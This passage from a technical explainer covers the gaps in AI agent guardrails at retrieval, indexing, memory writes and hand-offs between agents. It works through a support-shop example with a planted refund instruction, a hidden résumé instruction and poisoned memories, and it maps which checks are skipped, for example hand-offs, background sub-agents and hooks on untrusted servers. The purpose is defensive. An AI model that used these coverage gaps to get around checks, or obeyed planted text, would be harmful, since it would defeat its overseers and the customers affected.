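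A missed search matters for safety as well as quality. If the index also holds the shop's refund policy, the fixed pipeline has a chance to retrieve it on every question. A model with a search tool might propose a refund without looking at the policy. A hook on the search tool can't catch this, because it runs only when the tool is called. A check on the refund tool could refuse any refund unless the agent has looked up the policy earlier in the conversation. Tallam wants guardrails to record steps even where they don't intervene, to support rules like this one.

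The shop could also combine the designs, with the harness always adding the refund policy and the model searching past tickets through a tool. The policy is short, and the shop's own staff write it, so it needs less checking than tickets written by customers.

A developer can add a check without giving up the fixed pipeline. The harness is ordinary code, and it holds the retrieved passages as a plain list of documents before pasting them into the prompt, so a check can run on them there. One variant of LangChain's pipeline also saves that list in the agent's state, which gives later checks access to the separate documents. The developer has to write the check and call it from every place that retrieves documents, but the pipeline still always runs the search and calls the model only once.

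### Checks designed for retrieved passages

NVIDIA's guardrail library has a category of checks for retrieved passages, called retrieval rails. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a retrieval rail can reject a passage, which keeps it out of the prompt, or alter it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* places these rails immediately after retrieval and lists them separately from the rails that run before and after tool calls. A retrieval rail therefore fits the support agent's step 4 without treating the retriever as a tool.

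The library can run the search itself, or the developer can run it and give the library the passages. The second option suits a team that already has a retriever, but it depends on the developer passing the text in as retrieved passages. If other code pastes a ticket directly into the customer's message, the library cannot detect that the ticket came from a search.

Teams that don't want to run their whole agent through the library can call it as a separate service. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint where an application can send retrieved text to be checked without generating a model response. The shop's harness could send each ticket there and paste in only those that pass.

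A check at this point can detect a card number, an address or text that reads like an instruction to the agent. Because it handles passages one at a time, it can drop the planted ticket and keep the other two. It can't determine whether a passage is true, and it can determine whether this customer may read it only if the passage arrives with a record of its owner.

Other checks between retrieval and the answer test whether the documents are relevant. In another LangChain tutorial, a grader judges the retrieved documents, and if they are irrelevant, the agent rewrites the question and searches again. This should improve answers, but it offers little protection against planted text, because a malicious ticket about double charges is still relevant to a question about them.

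### A similarity threshold in a railway company

A relevance check can also compare embeddings instead of using a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps engineers consult three European railway specifications. Its users asked for protection against off-topic questions, so the developers added a guardrail.

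The guardrail relies on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A value of 1 means exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. For a question with embedding *q* and retrieved passages with embeddings *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, the system computes the average

*s* = (1/*k*) × [cos(*q*, *d*₁) + … + cos(*q*, *d*ₖ)]

and rejects the question if *s* is below 0.3. After the model has written an answer, the system compares the answer with the same passages and rejects it if the average is below 0.5. The developers chose both thresholds after a period of testing.

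Averaging the scores can cause errors in both directions. The system usually retrieves three passages. If one matches the question well, at 0.65, and the others score 0.10 and 0.08, the average is about 0.28. The system then rejects the question even though it has found a useful passage. Using the highest score would solve this, but it would also let the two irrelevant passages reach the model.

Five engineers with no experience of generative AI tested three releases in turn, rating each answer from 1 to 4:

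| Release | Answers with the lowest rating | Answers with the highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 23% |
| Second | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 15% | 62% |

In the first release, the testers reported that the guardrail's refusal message appeared when it wasn't needed. They saw an improvement in the second release, for which the developers had added keyword search to the retriever. A better retriever raises the average similarity, so fewer good questions should fall below the threshold. But the developers also removed the system prompt's instruction to refuse questions outside the railway industry, so some of the needless refusals may have come from the model rather than the threshold. Russo and colleagues don't report how many questions either check rejected, rightly or wrongly.

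The second round also showed that retrieved text can mislead a model even with a guardrail in place. The system was more likely to invent an answer when the passages were partly or wholly unrelated to the question, and rephrasing the question did not always help. The documents were official specifications, with no planted text. The guardrail checked whether the texts were similar in meaning, but not whether the passages contained an answer to the question or supported the one the model gave. The third release, which used a different model and processed tables separately, handled partly relevant passages better.

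These checks would do even less against deliberate manipulation. A planted ticket on the right subject raises the first average. If the model follows the ticket, its answer will probably resemble it, which raises the second average too. A similarity threshold is a reasonable way to catch off-topic questions and failed searches, as the railway engineers wanted, but the shop would need something else to catch the planted ticket.

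### Access control inside the document store

The checks so far act on passages after they leave the index. A document store can instead apply permissions during the search. According to AWS's *AgenticRetrieveStream*, an application can send the user's identity with a query and get back only documents the user may read. These permissions then apply to every program that searches the store, including code that skips the wrapper, as long as each program sends the right identity.

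AWS's *Knowledge Base Integration*, the guide to a code library for Bedrock, shows a search that fails with an error because access control is on but the application supplied no user. Failing is safer than returning unfiltered results, and the error makes the mistake obvious.

Access control determines whether a person may read a document, which a content check can't do. It doesn't check whether the document is accurate or contains planted instructions. For example, a customer may be entitled to read a ticket that someone has tampered with.

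Access control also doesn't suit the shop well. The agent searches past tickets to learn how staff solved similar problems, and most of those tickets belong to other customers. Restricting retrieval to each customer's own tickets would make the archive nearly useless. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications using Amazon Bedrock* describes the alternative of removing sensitive data before storing the documents. It recommends access control when the organisation must keep that data. The shop needs the solution in each ticket but not the name or address, so removing these in advance seems better.

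### Screening the assembled prompt

A check just before the model call covers both retriever designs and any forgotten code that adds its own text, as long as the check can distinguish the tickets from the rest of the prompt.

Microsoft's filter for models in the older version of Foundry relies on the developer to identify which text comes from documents. By default, it checks the latest user message for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content, and it can also check that message for attempts to manipulate the model. It checks retrieved documents for planted instructions only if the developer turns that check on and marks the documents with special tags. Microsoft also asks developers to escape special characters in the documents so that the filter can parse them.

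The fixed pipeline in LangChain's tutorial puts the passages in the system prompt without Microsoft's tags. If the shop copied that code and used Microsoft's filter with its default settings, the filter would examine the customer's complaint but not the three tickets. Both components would be working as documented, and the developer would see no error. Adding the tags and turning on the check would make the filter examine the tickets too.

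Developers can also screen prompts outside the agent's code. The proxy agentgateway, which passes requests to a language model, can apply Bedrock's guardrails to requests for any provider's model, so the shop could screen its prompts whichever framework assembled them. If a request breaks the policy, the proxy blocks the whole request and returns an error. One bad ticket would therefore leave the customer without an answer, whereas a retrieval rail would remove the ticket and let the agent continue.

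Prompt screening can check the text for forbidden content, and with good labels it can apply stricter rules to a ticket than to the shop's own instructions. It has no information about passages that the search discarded, and it can check who may read a passage only if the harness includes the passage's owner in the prompt.

### Retrieval on the provider's servers

With hosted file search, the developer uploads documents and the provider processes and retrieves them. According to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, Microsoft's agent service splits the documents into passages, computes and stores embeddings, searches by meaning and keyword, reranks the results and puts the best ones into the model's context.

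The model calls hosted file search like any other tool, but the developer's hooks don't cover it. OpenAI lists file search among the hosted tools that its tool guardrails don't cover. Indirect modelling works only if the harness runs the tool. A company that needs to check each ticket could run its own search and wrap it as a function tool, but it would then have to maintain an index.

Microsoft's service offers both File Search and Azure AI Search as built-in tools for agents, but only Azure AI Search is on Microsoft's April 2026 list of tools that support checks. The same tickets could therefore be checked for planted instructions if the agent retrieved them through Azure AI Search, but not if it used File Search.

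AWS's Bedrock handles retrieved passages differently depending on which operation the developer calls. The simplest operation searches a document store and writes an answer in a single request. A developer can attach a guardrail to it, but AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* warned in June 2026 that guardrails cover only the user's input and the model's response and "are not applied to the references retrieved from Knowledge Bases at runtime."

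In the shop example, such a guardrail might still catch another customer's address if the model repeated it in the reply, because the guardrail checks replies. It would be much less likely to catch the effect of the planted ticket. The customer's message is genuine, and a reply promising her a refund looks ordinary. The only suspicious text is in the ticket, which the guardrail never checks.

Bedrock has a separate operation that searches without writing an answer. AWS's guide to its code library describes a guardrail that runs during this search, removes filtered content from the results and reports the removal. A developer can therefore search with the guardrail on, build the prompt from the remaining passages and then call the model. This takes more code than the single request, but the guardrail checks the passages before they reach the model.

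Bedrock's newest option is agentic retrieval, in which a model splits a question into several searches and repeats them until it judges the results sufficient. The model can also fetch a whole document when a passage isn't enough, so it may read text that no search returned. AWS's *Use agentic retrieval to query a knowledge base* explains that a developer can attach a guardrail that blocks content but can't mask it. As of September 2026, the guide doesn't specify whether this guardrail examines the retrieved passages, the final answer or both.

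The service reports each step as it happens, including the planned searches, their results and any whole documents it fetches. These reports are observe-only, but the shop can use them to record which tickets influenced an answer and to hold back the reply if one was unsuitable. They can also help check what the guardrail covers. A developer can add a harmless test document containing a phrase the guardrail should block, ask a question that retrieves it, and see whether the phrase still appears in the search results or the answer.

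## Can a guardrail see embedding, indexing and memory?

The tickets that the support agent retrieves at step 4 are submitted and indexed long before the conversation starts. Suppose a customer submits the ticket with the planted refund instruction on 3 March. After staff close it, the shop's nightly indexing job splits it into passages, embeds them and adds them to the vector index. On 24 March another customer complains about a double charge, and the retriever returns the passage containing the instruction.

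| Stage | When | Agent session running? | What a check could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the ticket | night of 3 March | no | the whole ticket, then its passages |
| Embedding the passages | night of 3 March | no | passages going in, numbers coming out |
| Writing to the index | night of 3 March | no | passages and their embeddings |
| Embedding the new question | 24 March | yes | the customer's message |
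| Searching the index | 24 March | yes | the passages returned |
| Calling the model | 24 March | yes | the assembled prompt |

A session hook fires only while the harness is running a conversation. The indexing job is a separate program that never starts the harness, so no session hook can fire during the first three stages, whichever framework the shop uses. The shop's developers can still check tickets during those stages by adding a check to the job's own code. A check works well there because no customer is waiting and the job can set a doubtful ticket aside for a person to read.

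An approval at this stage is also the kind of remembered result Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If the shop improves its check in April, the March tickets have passed only the old version, so the job has to scan them again.

### Embedding events

The retriever also computes an embedding during the session, at step 3. A hook is possible there, but LangChain has long lacked one. In an old support thread from Langfuse, whose software records the activity of language-model applications, a user asked how to track embedding calls made through LangChain and was told that LangChain's callback system did not support them. The suggested workaround was to record each call manually, with its token count but without the full text. This helps track costs but leaves no record of what the application embedded. LangChain's current callback guide still lists no embedding event.

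LlamaIndex's embedding event only counts texts, but two other events are more useful for security. According to LlamaIndex, one logs text before and after splitting, and the other logs each document with the passages made from it. If the shop built its index with LlamaIndex, it could use these events to record text just before embedding. They are also only for logging, so a check that must keep a ticket out of the index belongs in the indexing code.

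### Why the check belongs on the text

Even a blocking hook on the embedding call would be useful mainly for inspecting the input text. The output is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, none of which stands for "home address" or "instruction". A hook could check that the list has the right length, or compare it with other embeddings to find texts on similar subjects. The planted ticket would pass both checks, because it is about double charges.

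Embeddings retain much of the text's content. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, warns that attackers can invert embeddings and recover significant amounts of the source text. A classifier might therefore learn to recognise some planted instructions from embeddings alone, but these are a degraded copy of text that the indexing job already has in full. Inversion also means that the shop should protect its embeddings as carefully as its tickets, since deleting the text and keeping the embeddings does not make the archive anonymous.

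### Embedding calls send data out

Many applications compute embeddings by sending text to another company's service. If the shop does this, its nightly job sends out every closed ticket, including any names, addresses and card numbers that customers typed. At step 3, the retriever sends out the new customer's message too. A check on tool calls doesn't run on either transfer, because neither is a tool call.

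A check on user input could remove a card number from the message at step 2. But if the harness gives the cleaned message to the model and the original to the retriever, the card number still leaves the shop.

Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), an internal assessment of the company's agent governance toolkit, describes a policy that allows or denies outgoing connections by domain. Such a policy could stop the indexing job from sending ticket text to an embedding service the shop hasn't approved, but it wouldn't restrict what ticket text the job sends to an approved one. The toolkit also has patterns for US social security numbers and credit card numbers, but it applies them to tool arguments, so an embedding call would bypass them.

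The shop could keep the text in-house by running an embedding model on its own machines. Filtering out personal details before embedding gives less complete protection, since the filter will miss some, but it also limits what an attacker could recover from the index.

### Checks before indexing

A check at this stage can use information that is later lost, such as a document's formatting. In one of OWASP's examples, a job applicant submits a résumé that contains instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. A screening system indexes the résumé, and when a recruiter later asks about the applicant, the model follows the hidden instructions. Once ordinary extraction has discarded the formatting, a check on the retrieved passage can't detect that the instructions were hidden from human readers. OWASP recommends using extraction tools that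 detect hidden content and validating every document before it enters the store.

Splitting a ticket into passages also loses information. If an instruction starts at the end of one passage and finishes at the start of the next, each half may look harmless, so the shop should check the whole ticket before splitting it.

MemoryGuard, a component of Microsoft's toolkit, validates text before a program writes it to a document store or an agent's memory. It applies seven patterns for planted instructions and six for code. It also looks for excessive special characters and Unicode tricks such as letters that resemble other letters. MemoryGuard logs every attempted write and fails closed, so an error during validation blocks the write. Such patterns are easy to test but limited. Microsoft acknowledges that another pattern-based detector in the toolkit misses paraphrases and languages other than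 English.

As of April 2026, none of the toolkit's framework adapters called MemoryGuard, so a developer who installed the toolkit and assumed it protected the index would have been wrong. Dapr users have a similar problem when a hook they register never runs.

Also, nothing checked an entry when an agent read it. Text stored before the shop installed MemoryGuard could therefore still reach the model, as could text that someone tampered with during indexing. The shop could deal with the older tickets by running MemoryGuard's bulk scan of existing entries on the day of installation. The toolkit does not verify the embeddings themselves, and Microsoft lists no remedy for tampering with them.

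### Memory and the tool-call hook

An agent's memory is text that the agent or its harness saves in one session and loads in a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers email. Like a ticket in the index, a memory can go unread for weeks, but it is often written during a session, when a hook can fire.

*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into initialization, input, memory, decision and execution, with a layer of protection for each. Its prototype runs on OpenClaw, which keeps long-term memory in files. The memory layer uses the hook that runs before tool calls, and acts only if the call is about to modify a memory file. This is indirect modelling again, applied to a memory write instead of a retriever.

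In one of their two case studies, an agent reads a web page that contains planted instructions. A check on tool results may raise a warning or restrict the agent's tools, but the text may still influence the model. If it does, the model calls a tool to add the instructions to `MEMORY.md`, a file that later sessions will load. The memory layer examines the proposed change and blocks it. Otherwise, a later conversation could load the instructions as trusted notes and act on them after the web page has left the context.

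This protection works only when the model changes its memory through a tool. Some harnesses also write memory themselves. For instance, when a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. If the harness saves that summary with its own code, no tool call triggers the memory layer, so a planted instruction that survives in the summary enters memory unchecked. The AgentWard design includes checks on session summaries and on reading from memory, but the prototype checks only changes to memory files at the tool boundary.

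A shell command is a tool call, so the hook fires, but the check must then determine whether the command will alter a memory file, which may not be obvious from the command's text.

A developer can close the first gap by putting the check inside the function that saves memory and making both the model's tool and the harness call that function. The prototype shows that a developer can attach a memory check at this hook. Zhang and colleagues present their case studies as demonstrations and report no success rates, so how many bad writes the check would stop is unknown.

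### Four gates in MAPLE-Guard

A note can also look harmless when an agent saves it and do harm only after other agents begin to use it. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, study systems in which agents have private memories and also share some. Their guard has a gate at four points:

1. **Write.** The gate rejects text that matches patterns for passwords and other secrets. It can also quarantine a memory, which keeps the text but makes it inactive, or add a notice that the text is unverified.
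2. **Retrieval.** The gate ranks the memories that match a query, removes the risky ones and lets the rest into the prompt.
3. **Promotion.** When an agent asks to move a private memory into shared memory, the gate applies the strictest risk limit of the four.
4. **Cross-agent reuse.** Before another agent uses a shared memory, the gate checks that the memory is active and that this agent may have access to it.

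The first three gates use a risk score, which is a weighted sum of eight signals between 0 and 1:

*r* = 0.24*p* + 0.20*l* + 0.14*s* + 0.14*i* + 0.12*b* + 0.10*t* + 0.04*d* + 0.02*a*

Here *p* measures how doubtful the text's origin is, *l* counts signs that it has passed between agents or come from outside, and *s* counts claims of success such as "verified". *i* measures wording that resembles an instruction, *b* measures links to particular multiple-choice answers, and *t* measures phrases that might serve as a trigger. *d* is the share of retrieved memories that favour the same answer, and *a* is distrust of the agent that wrote the text. The guard computes all eight with fixed patterns and arithmetic, without a language model.

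Suppose the support agent tries to save a sentence from a customer's message: "Staff verified that refunds without an order lookup are successful." If the harness labels the text as external, *p* is 0.85. The two claims of success make *s* 0.46. With one sign of outside origin (*l* = 0.18) and the default level of distrust (*a* = 0.5), the score is about 0.31, which is below the limits for writing (0.50), retrieval (0.48) and promotion (0.34). The write gate still quarantines the sentence, because a separate rule covers text of doubtful origin that contains claims of its own reliability. If the write gate had missed it, the external label alone would have been enough for the promotion gate to refuse to share it.

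All this depends on accurate records of where each memory came from, which Xiong and colleagues assume an attacker can't forge. The fourth gate also runs only when agents reach shared memory through a broker, a component that controls access, so agents that read the store directly bypass the gate.

### What each gate contributes

The main experiments used eight agents, three of them under the attacker's control, which worked on each task for three rounds. Xiong and colleagues report two measures from the last round:

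- **Defence success** (their MDSR@3) is the share of tasks in which enough of the agents outside the attacker's control answered correctly. The threshold is half or a strict majority, depending on the benchmark.
- **Retrieval damage** (their RDA@3) is the share of those agents' answers in which the agent had retrieved a poisoned memory and then failed the task.

The two percentages don't add up to 100% because one counts tasks and the other counts answers. Retrieval damage also includes cases where the agent would have failed even without the poison.

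The researchers removed one gate at a time to measure its contribution. They used questions about long user histories, with an attack that plants false records of past experience. The full guard had 73.6% defence success and 0.9% retrieval damage. Without the promotion gate, success fell to 60.0% and damage rose to 14.5%. Removing the write, retrieval or cross-agent gate caused smaller losses. This makes sense because promotion exposes all the other agents to a bad memory that would affect only one if it stayed in a private store.

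They also compared the full guard with a version that acts only at retrieval but uses the same risk score, labels and feedback. The agents had to choose actions in simulated apps, and the researchers varied which agents could message each other:

| Network of agents | Success, full guard | Success, retrieval only | Damage, full guard | Damage, retrieval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92.7% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
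| Chain | 82.5% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 52.5% |
| Tree | 86.8% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Random | 91.7% | 73.3% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Mean | 88.4% | 65.0% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The full guard had a higher success rate in every network, with a lead ranging from 7 points in the tree to 41 in the chain. Each figure comes from a single run configured for 200 tasks, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

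A bigger reservation is that the guard relied on feedback a shop would not have. After each task, the test program checked the agents' success against the benchmark's reference answers and passed the result to the guard, which adjusted its trust in the memories they had used. When the researchers kept all four gates but withheld this feedback, success fell to 67.7% and damage rose to 16.3%. Withholding it therefore did nearly as much harm as removing three gates. The researchers did not test a retrieval-only guard without the feedback, so it is still unclear how much the extra gates would add in ordinary use.

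More gates also can't make up for an inaccurate detector. PIGuard, a trained detector of planted instructions, acted only at retrieval in these experiments. Yet against attacks through tools, with Google's Gemma as the agents' model, it achieved 60.5% success, compared with 33.3% for MAPLE-Guard's four gates. Several of MAPLE-Guard's patterns match phrases such as "choose option B", which suit multiple-choice tests better than customer service. PIGuard and the full MAPLE-Guard together worked better than PIGuard alone in both settings where the researchers tried the combination. On the long-history questions, success rose from 55.4% to 69.6%, as one would expect if coverage and accuracy both matter.

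The benefit was much smaller in larger systems. With 30 agents, the guard reduced retrieval damage only from 26.5% to 23.2%, and with 50 agents from 24.3% to 21.8%. These systems also had more attackers, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

### OWASP's recommendations

OWASP added vector and embedding weaknesses to its ten main risks for language-model applications in the 2025 edition. The category ranks ninth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The order depends mostly on opinion, since Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents the rest. A low rank across all applications doesn't mean the risk is low for a shop whose customers can write to its archive.

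The 2025 text covers leaks between users who share an index, embedding inversion and poisoned data, among other risks. OWASP makes four recommendations:

- Restrict access to the vector store and keep different groups' data strictly separate within it.
- Accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and audit the store regularly for hidden code and poisoned documents.
- Review data from different sources before combining it, and label it so that access rules can apply.
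- Keep detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter.

The shop can't follow the second recommendation literally because its tickets come from customers, so it has to rely more on checking and cleaning the ticket text. The fourth recommendation needs just an observe-only hook. If staff discover the planted ticket in April, the log will show which conversations retrieved it, and they can review the refunds that followed.

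OWASP's text does not list the risk of sending documents to an outside embedding service. Help Net Security reports that the 2026 list also leaves risks to OWASP's separate list for agents once a model has tools and carries memory between sessions. A developer who works only from the list for language-model applications could secure the ticket index and overlook the agent's own notes.

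## Do guardrails follow work handed to another agent?

At step 10, the support agent passes the disputed delivery fee to a billing agent. Whether the support agent's checks still apply after that depends on how the shop has connected the two agents. There are four common arrangements:

- In a hand-off, the billing agent takes over the conversation and answers the customer itself.
- When the support agent calls the billing agent as a tool, the billing agent does a limited job and returns a result, and the support agent writes the answer.
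- A sub-agent in the same harness also reports back to the agent that started it, but one set of hooks can apply to both.
- A remote agent runs on someone else's computers, and the shop's harness exchanges messages with it over a network.

An agent called as a tool is very similar to a sub-agent, and Claude Code starts its sub-agents with a tool call. The important difference is where developers attach the checks. They attach guardrails to individual agents and tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK, while most hooks in Claude Code belong to the session and apply to every agent in it.

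### A hand-off in the OpenAI Agents SDK

Suppose the shop uses OpenAI's SDK. The support agent has an input guardrail that looks for attempts to manipulate the model and an output guardrail that looks for home addresses. The billing agent has its own input guardrail, which looks for card numbers. Under the rules that OpenAI sets out, a conversation with a hand-off goes like this:

1. The customer's message arrives, and the support agent's input guardrail checks it.
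2. The support agent's model requests the hand-off. No tool guardrail checks this request.
3. The billing agent receives the conversation. Its input guardrail doesn't run, because input guardrails run only for the first agent.
4. The billing agent calls the refund tool, and the guardrail attached to that tool runs.
5. The billing agent answers the customer. The support agent's output guardrail doesn't run, because output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output.

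The address check therefore covers only the conversations that the support agent finishes itself. A developer who tests the support agent on its own will find that the check works. To cover the rest, the shop has to add the same output guardrail to every agent that might answer last. It also has to move the card-number check to the support agent, because the billing agent is never first in this workflow.

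Only the guardrail on the refund tool keeps working unchanged, because it is attached to the tool rather than to an agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

Tool guardrails in OpenAI's SDK don't cover hand-off requests, although the SDK presents a hand-off to the model as a tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_billing_agent`. *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's guardrail guide, explains that the SDK runs hand-offs through a separate path. In March 2026, the English edition listed only hosted and built-in tools as exceptions, so a developer relying on it could reasonably have assumed that a tool guardrail could cover a hand-off.

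Developers can control the transfer in other ways. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, they can offer a hand-off only in runs that meet a condition, or write a custom hand-off in which their own code picks the receiving agent when the model requests a transfer. They can also have the model attach a small structured note, such as the reason for the transfer, and run a function that logs it.

### What the billing agent receives

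By default, the billing agent receives the entire conversation. If the support agent found its tickets through a search tool, that conversation includes the search results, so the planted ticket and the other customer's address reach a second model without a new search. A check on the search tool would have caught them earlier, but nothing checks them at the transfer.

A developer can change what the next agent reads by writing an input filter, a function that receives the history and returns an edited version. OpenAI supplies a ready-made filter that removes all tool calls and results. This would remove the tickets, but also the order details that the billing agent may need. It would keep the support agent's own messages. If the planted ticket had already led the support agent to write that staff had approved the refund, the billing agent would still read that sentence, but without the ticket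 that prompted it.

A developer can set one filter for all hand-offs in a run, but a filter on a particular hand-off overrides it. Suppose the shop removes addresses with a general filter, and a developer later gives the billing hand-off its own filter to shorten the history. The billing agent will then receive the addresses unless the new filter removes them too.

### The billing agent as a tool

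OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling an agent as a tool when a manager agent should stay responsible for the answer. This arrangement also suits the shop's address check, because the support agent then sends every reply. The support agent's model writes a request to the billing agent, which returns only its result. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Check | Hand-off to billing | Billing called as a tool |
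|---|---|---|
| Support agent's input guardrail | runs | runs |
| Billing agent's input guardrail | doesn't run | not documented |
| Support agent's output guardrail | doesn't run | runs on the final reply |
| Billing agent's output guardrail | runs on the final reply | not documented |
| Guardrail on the refund tool | runs | runs |
| Tool guardrail on the call to billing | not available | no direct option |
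| Human approval of a refund | pauses the run | pauses the outer run |

OpenAI's guides describe the billing agent's work as a nested run, but they don't specify whether that agent counts as the first and last agent in that run. A developer who relies on the billing agent's own guardrails should test them with a message they should block.

The SDK's built-in `asTool()`, which turns an agent into a tool, has no direct option for tool guardrails. Security add-ons can have the same gap. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* tells users of the company's adapter to wrap the function tools they write, but not to wrap hand-offs or `asTool()`. The shop could instead write an ordinary function tool that runs the billing agent, then attach guardrails to that tool. This is indirect modelling again, with an agent in place of the retriever. The guardrails would check the request and the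 result, but not the billing agent's steps in between.

Approval requests carry over to other agents more reliably than guardrails do. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that approvals apply across the whole run, including agents reached by a hand-off and agents nested through `asTool()`. If a nested billing agent calls a refund tool that requires approval, the outer run pauses and returns the request to the shop's application. The developer can also require approval for the call to the billing agent, so that a person can stop the agent before it starts. OpenAI describes this behaviour for `asTool()`, so a shop that writes its own wrapper should check that approval requests still reach its application.

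An approval can also cover more than the reviewer intended. A reviewer can choose to keep approving the same tool for the rest of the run, and a run continues when one agent hands off to another. Someone who approves a $20 refund by the support agent this way might also be approving a later $500 refund by the billing agent.

Logging a nested agent's steps used to be difficult. In *Getting Agent events with agents-as-tools*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of OpenAI's agent SDK couldn't get a nested agent's tool calls to appear in the outer agent's event stream, and eventually gave up on the SDK. The SDK's Python reference, *Agents*, now includes an event that reports what a nested agent does, which agent did it and which tool call started that agent. The developer's function receives these events but returns nothing, so it can record a step but can't stop it.

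### Sub-agents in Claude Code

Claude Code's hooks cover more of the work handed to sub-agents. According to Anthropic, hooks from settings files, plugins and an administrator's managed settings also run inside sub-agents, and each hook receives the calling agent's identifier and type. If the shop had built its support system on Claude Code, a hook on the refund tool could allow only the `billing` sub-agent to issue refunds. A custom sub-agent's type is the name in its definition file, so the shop would also have to control who can edit those files.

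A hook on the event that marks a sub-agent's start can't block the sub-agent. It can only add text to the sub-agent's context or record that it started. To block a sub-agent, a developer can put a hook on the Agent tool, which the main agent calls to start one. That hook runs before the call and can inspect the task and deny the call. But the start event also fires when Claude resumes an existing sub-agent and when a member of an agent team handles a new message. Those cases may not involve a call to the Agent tool, so the hook might not cover them.

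Checking what the sub-agent sends back is harder than it looks. The obvious place is a hook that runs after the Agent tool and reads its result. In two cases, that result doesn't contain the report:

- If the sub-agent works in the background, the Agent tool returns when the work moves there, before the report exists.
- In auto mode, where a classifier decides on many permissions instead of the user, recent versions of Claude Code give the sub-agent a separate tool called SubagentHandback for delivering its report. The Agent tool's result then holds only a short note about the delivery.

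A hook that scans the Agent tool's result for addresses would find nothing in either case, and the developer would see no error. In auto mode, the check has to go on SubagentHandback.

A hook can refer most tool calls to the user, but if it does this for SubagentHandback, no prompt appears and the report goes through, even if the classifier objects. Only a denial stops it. After a denial, Claude Code tells the sub-agent to deliver the report again, up to three times. If the hook keeps denying it, the sub-agent ends without delivering a report through SubagentHandback, and the waiting conversation receives a note saying so.

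Developers can also write hooks into a sub-agent's own definition file. These hooks run only while that sub-agent is working, and Claude Code removes them afterward. If the file belongs to a project, its hooks run only if the user has accepted a dialog saying that the project's folder is trustworthy. Running Claude Code non-interactively, as an automated job would, doesn't count as acceptance. The shop could test a `billing` sub-agent on a developer's laptop, where someone has accepted the dialog, then run it on a new server where its hooks never fire. A rule that must always apply therefore belongs in managed settings rather than in a sub-agent's file.

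When a background sub-agent in a non-interactive session needs a permission and nobody can answer a prompt, Claude Code runs any hooks for permission requests. If no hook allows or denies the call, Claude Code denies it.

### Remote agents

A remote agent's steps run in a harness that the shop doesn't control. Suppose the payment company offers a dispute agent that the shop's support agent can contact. The shop can check the message it sends and the answer it receives, but it can't put a hook on the dispute agent's searches, tool calls or further delegations unless the payment company provides one. As with an outside embedding service, the company also receives whatever the message contains, so the shop has to remove private details before sending it.

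The same boundary can appear when a company moves its agent to a hosted service. OpenAI's SDK runs inside the customer's application, while OpenAI runs the harness for its Agents API. An agent on the Agents API can still call functions in the customer's application. If the shop moved its billing agent there but kept the refund function in its own application, a limit inside that function would still apply.

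A Claude Code hook can stop applying when work moves from a developer's machine to the cloud. Cloud sessions support the same hook events as local ones, but they don't read the settings file in the user's home directory, so hooks defined there run only locally. Checks also don't carry over automatically between one company's products. OpenAI warns that applications built with its SDK don't inherit the automatic review feature of Codex, its coding agent.

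### Metis: copying the gate and shortening the tool list

A harness can also be designed to pass its checks on to child agents. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness for software agents that gives every child agent a copy of its parent's permission gate, the component that allows a tool call, denies it or asks the user. The copy keeps the parent's rules but starts with no record of earlier denials.

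Each child also receives a reduced list of tools. Let *P* be the parent's tools, *R* the tools allowed for this type of child, *C* the tools allowed for this particular task, and *D* the tools forbidden to this type. The child's tools are

*T* = (*P* ∩ *R* ∩ *C*) \ *D*

Suppose the support agent can search tickets, look up orders and issue refunds. The profile for billing agents allows order lookups, refunds and invoices, and the support agent lists order lookups and invoices for this task. The billing agent can then only look up orders. It can't issue refunds because the support agent didn't list them for the task, and it can't issue invoices because the support agent had no invoice tool to pass on. A missing list counts as no restriction, so if nobody writes *R*, *C* or *D*, the child agent gets every tool the parent has.

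Yu tested these protections by removing them. With the copied gate and the reduced list in place, the harness blocked an action defined as unauthorised for the test, and five tools the child might have used to get around its limits were hidden from it. With both protections removed, the action went ahead and all five tools were visible.

This shows that the protections work in the tested case, but little more. Each condition had only one deterministic test. Yu removed both protections together, so the result doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. In another test, the gate correctly decided ten permission requests, one authorised and one unauthorised for each of five ways of making a change, including a shell command and an MCP tool. None of the changes were carried out.

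The gate also controls only a child agent's actions, not what it reads. Yu points out that untrusted text can pass from a parent's tool result into a child's prompt, and from the child's answer into something the parent later writes. Parent and child also share a host machine and may share network access. In the shop, a copied gate would stop a billing agent from issuing a forbidden refund, but the planted ticket could still influence a permitted one.

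### DelegateGuard: permissions tied to a purpose

A shorter tool list doesn't limit what an agent sends through the tools it keeps. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with permissions that cover the data and its destination as well as the operation. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a planted instruction for the worker to send the contract's restrictions to an outside web address. The agent can't withhold the contract text, because the worker needs it to do the formatting.

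Each agent holds a grant, a record of what it may do and for what purpose. When an agent delegates, the new grant can't add anything to the agent's own, and it must allow fewer further delegations. For the shop, two grants might look like this:

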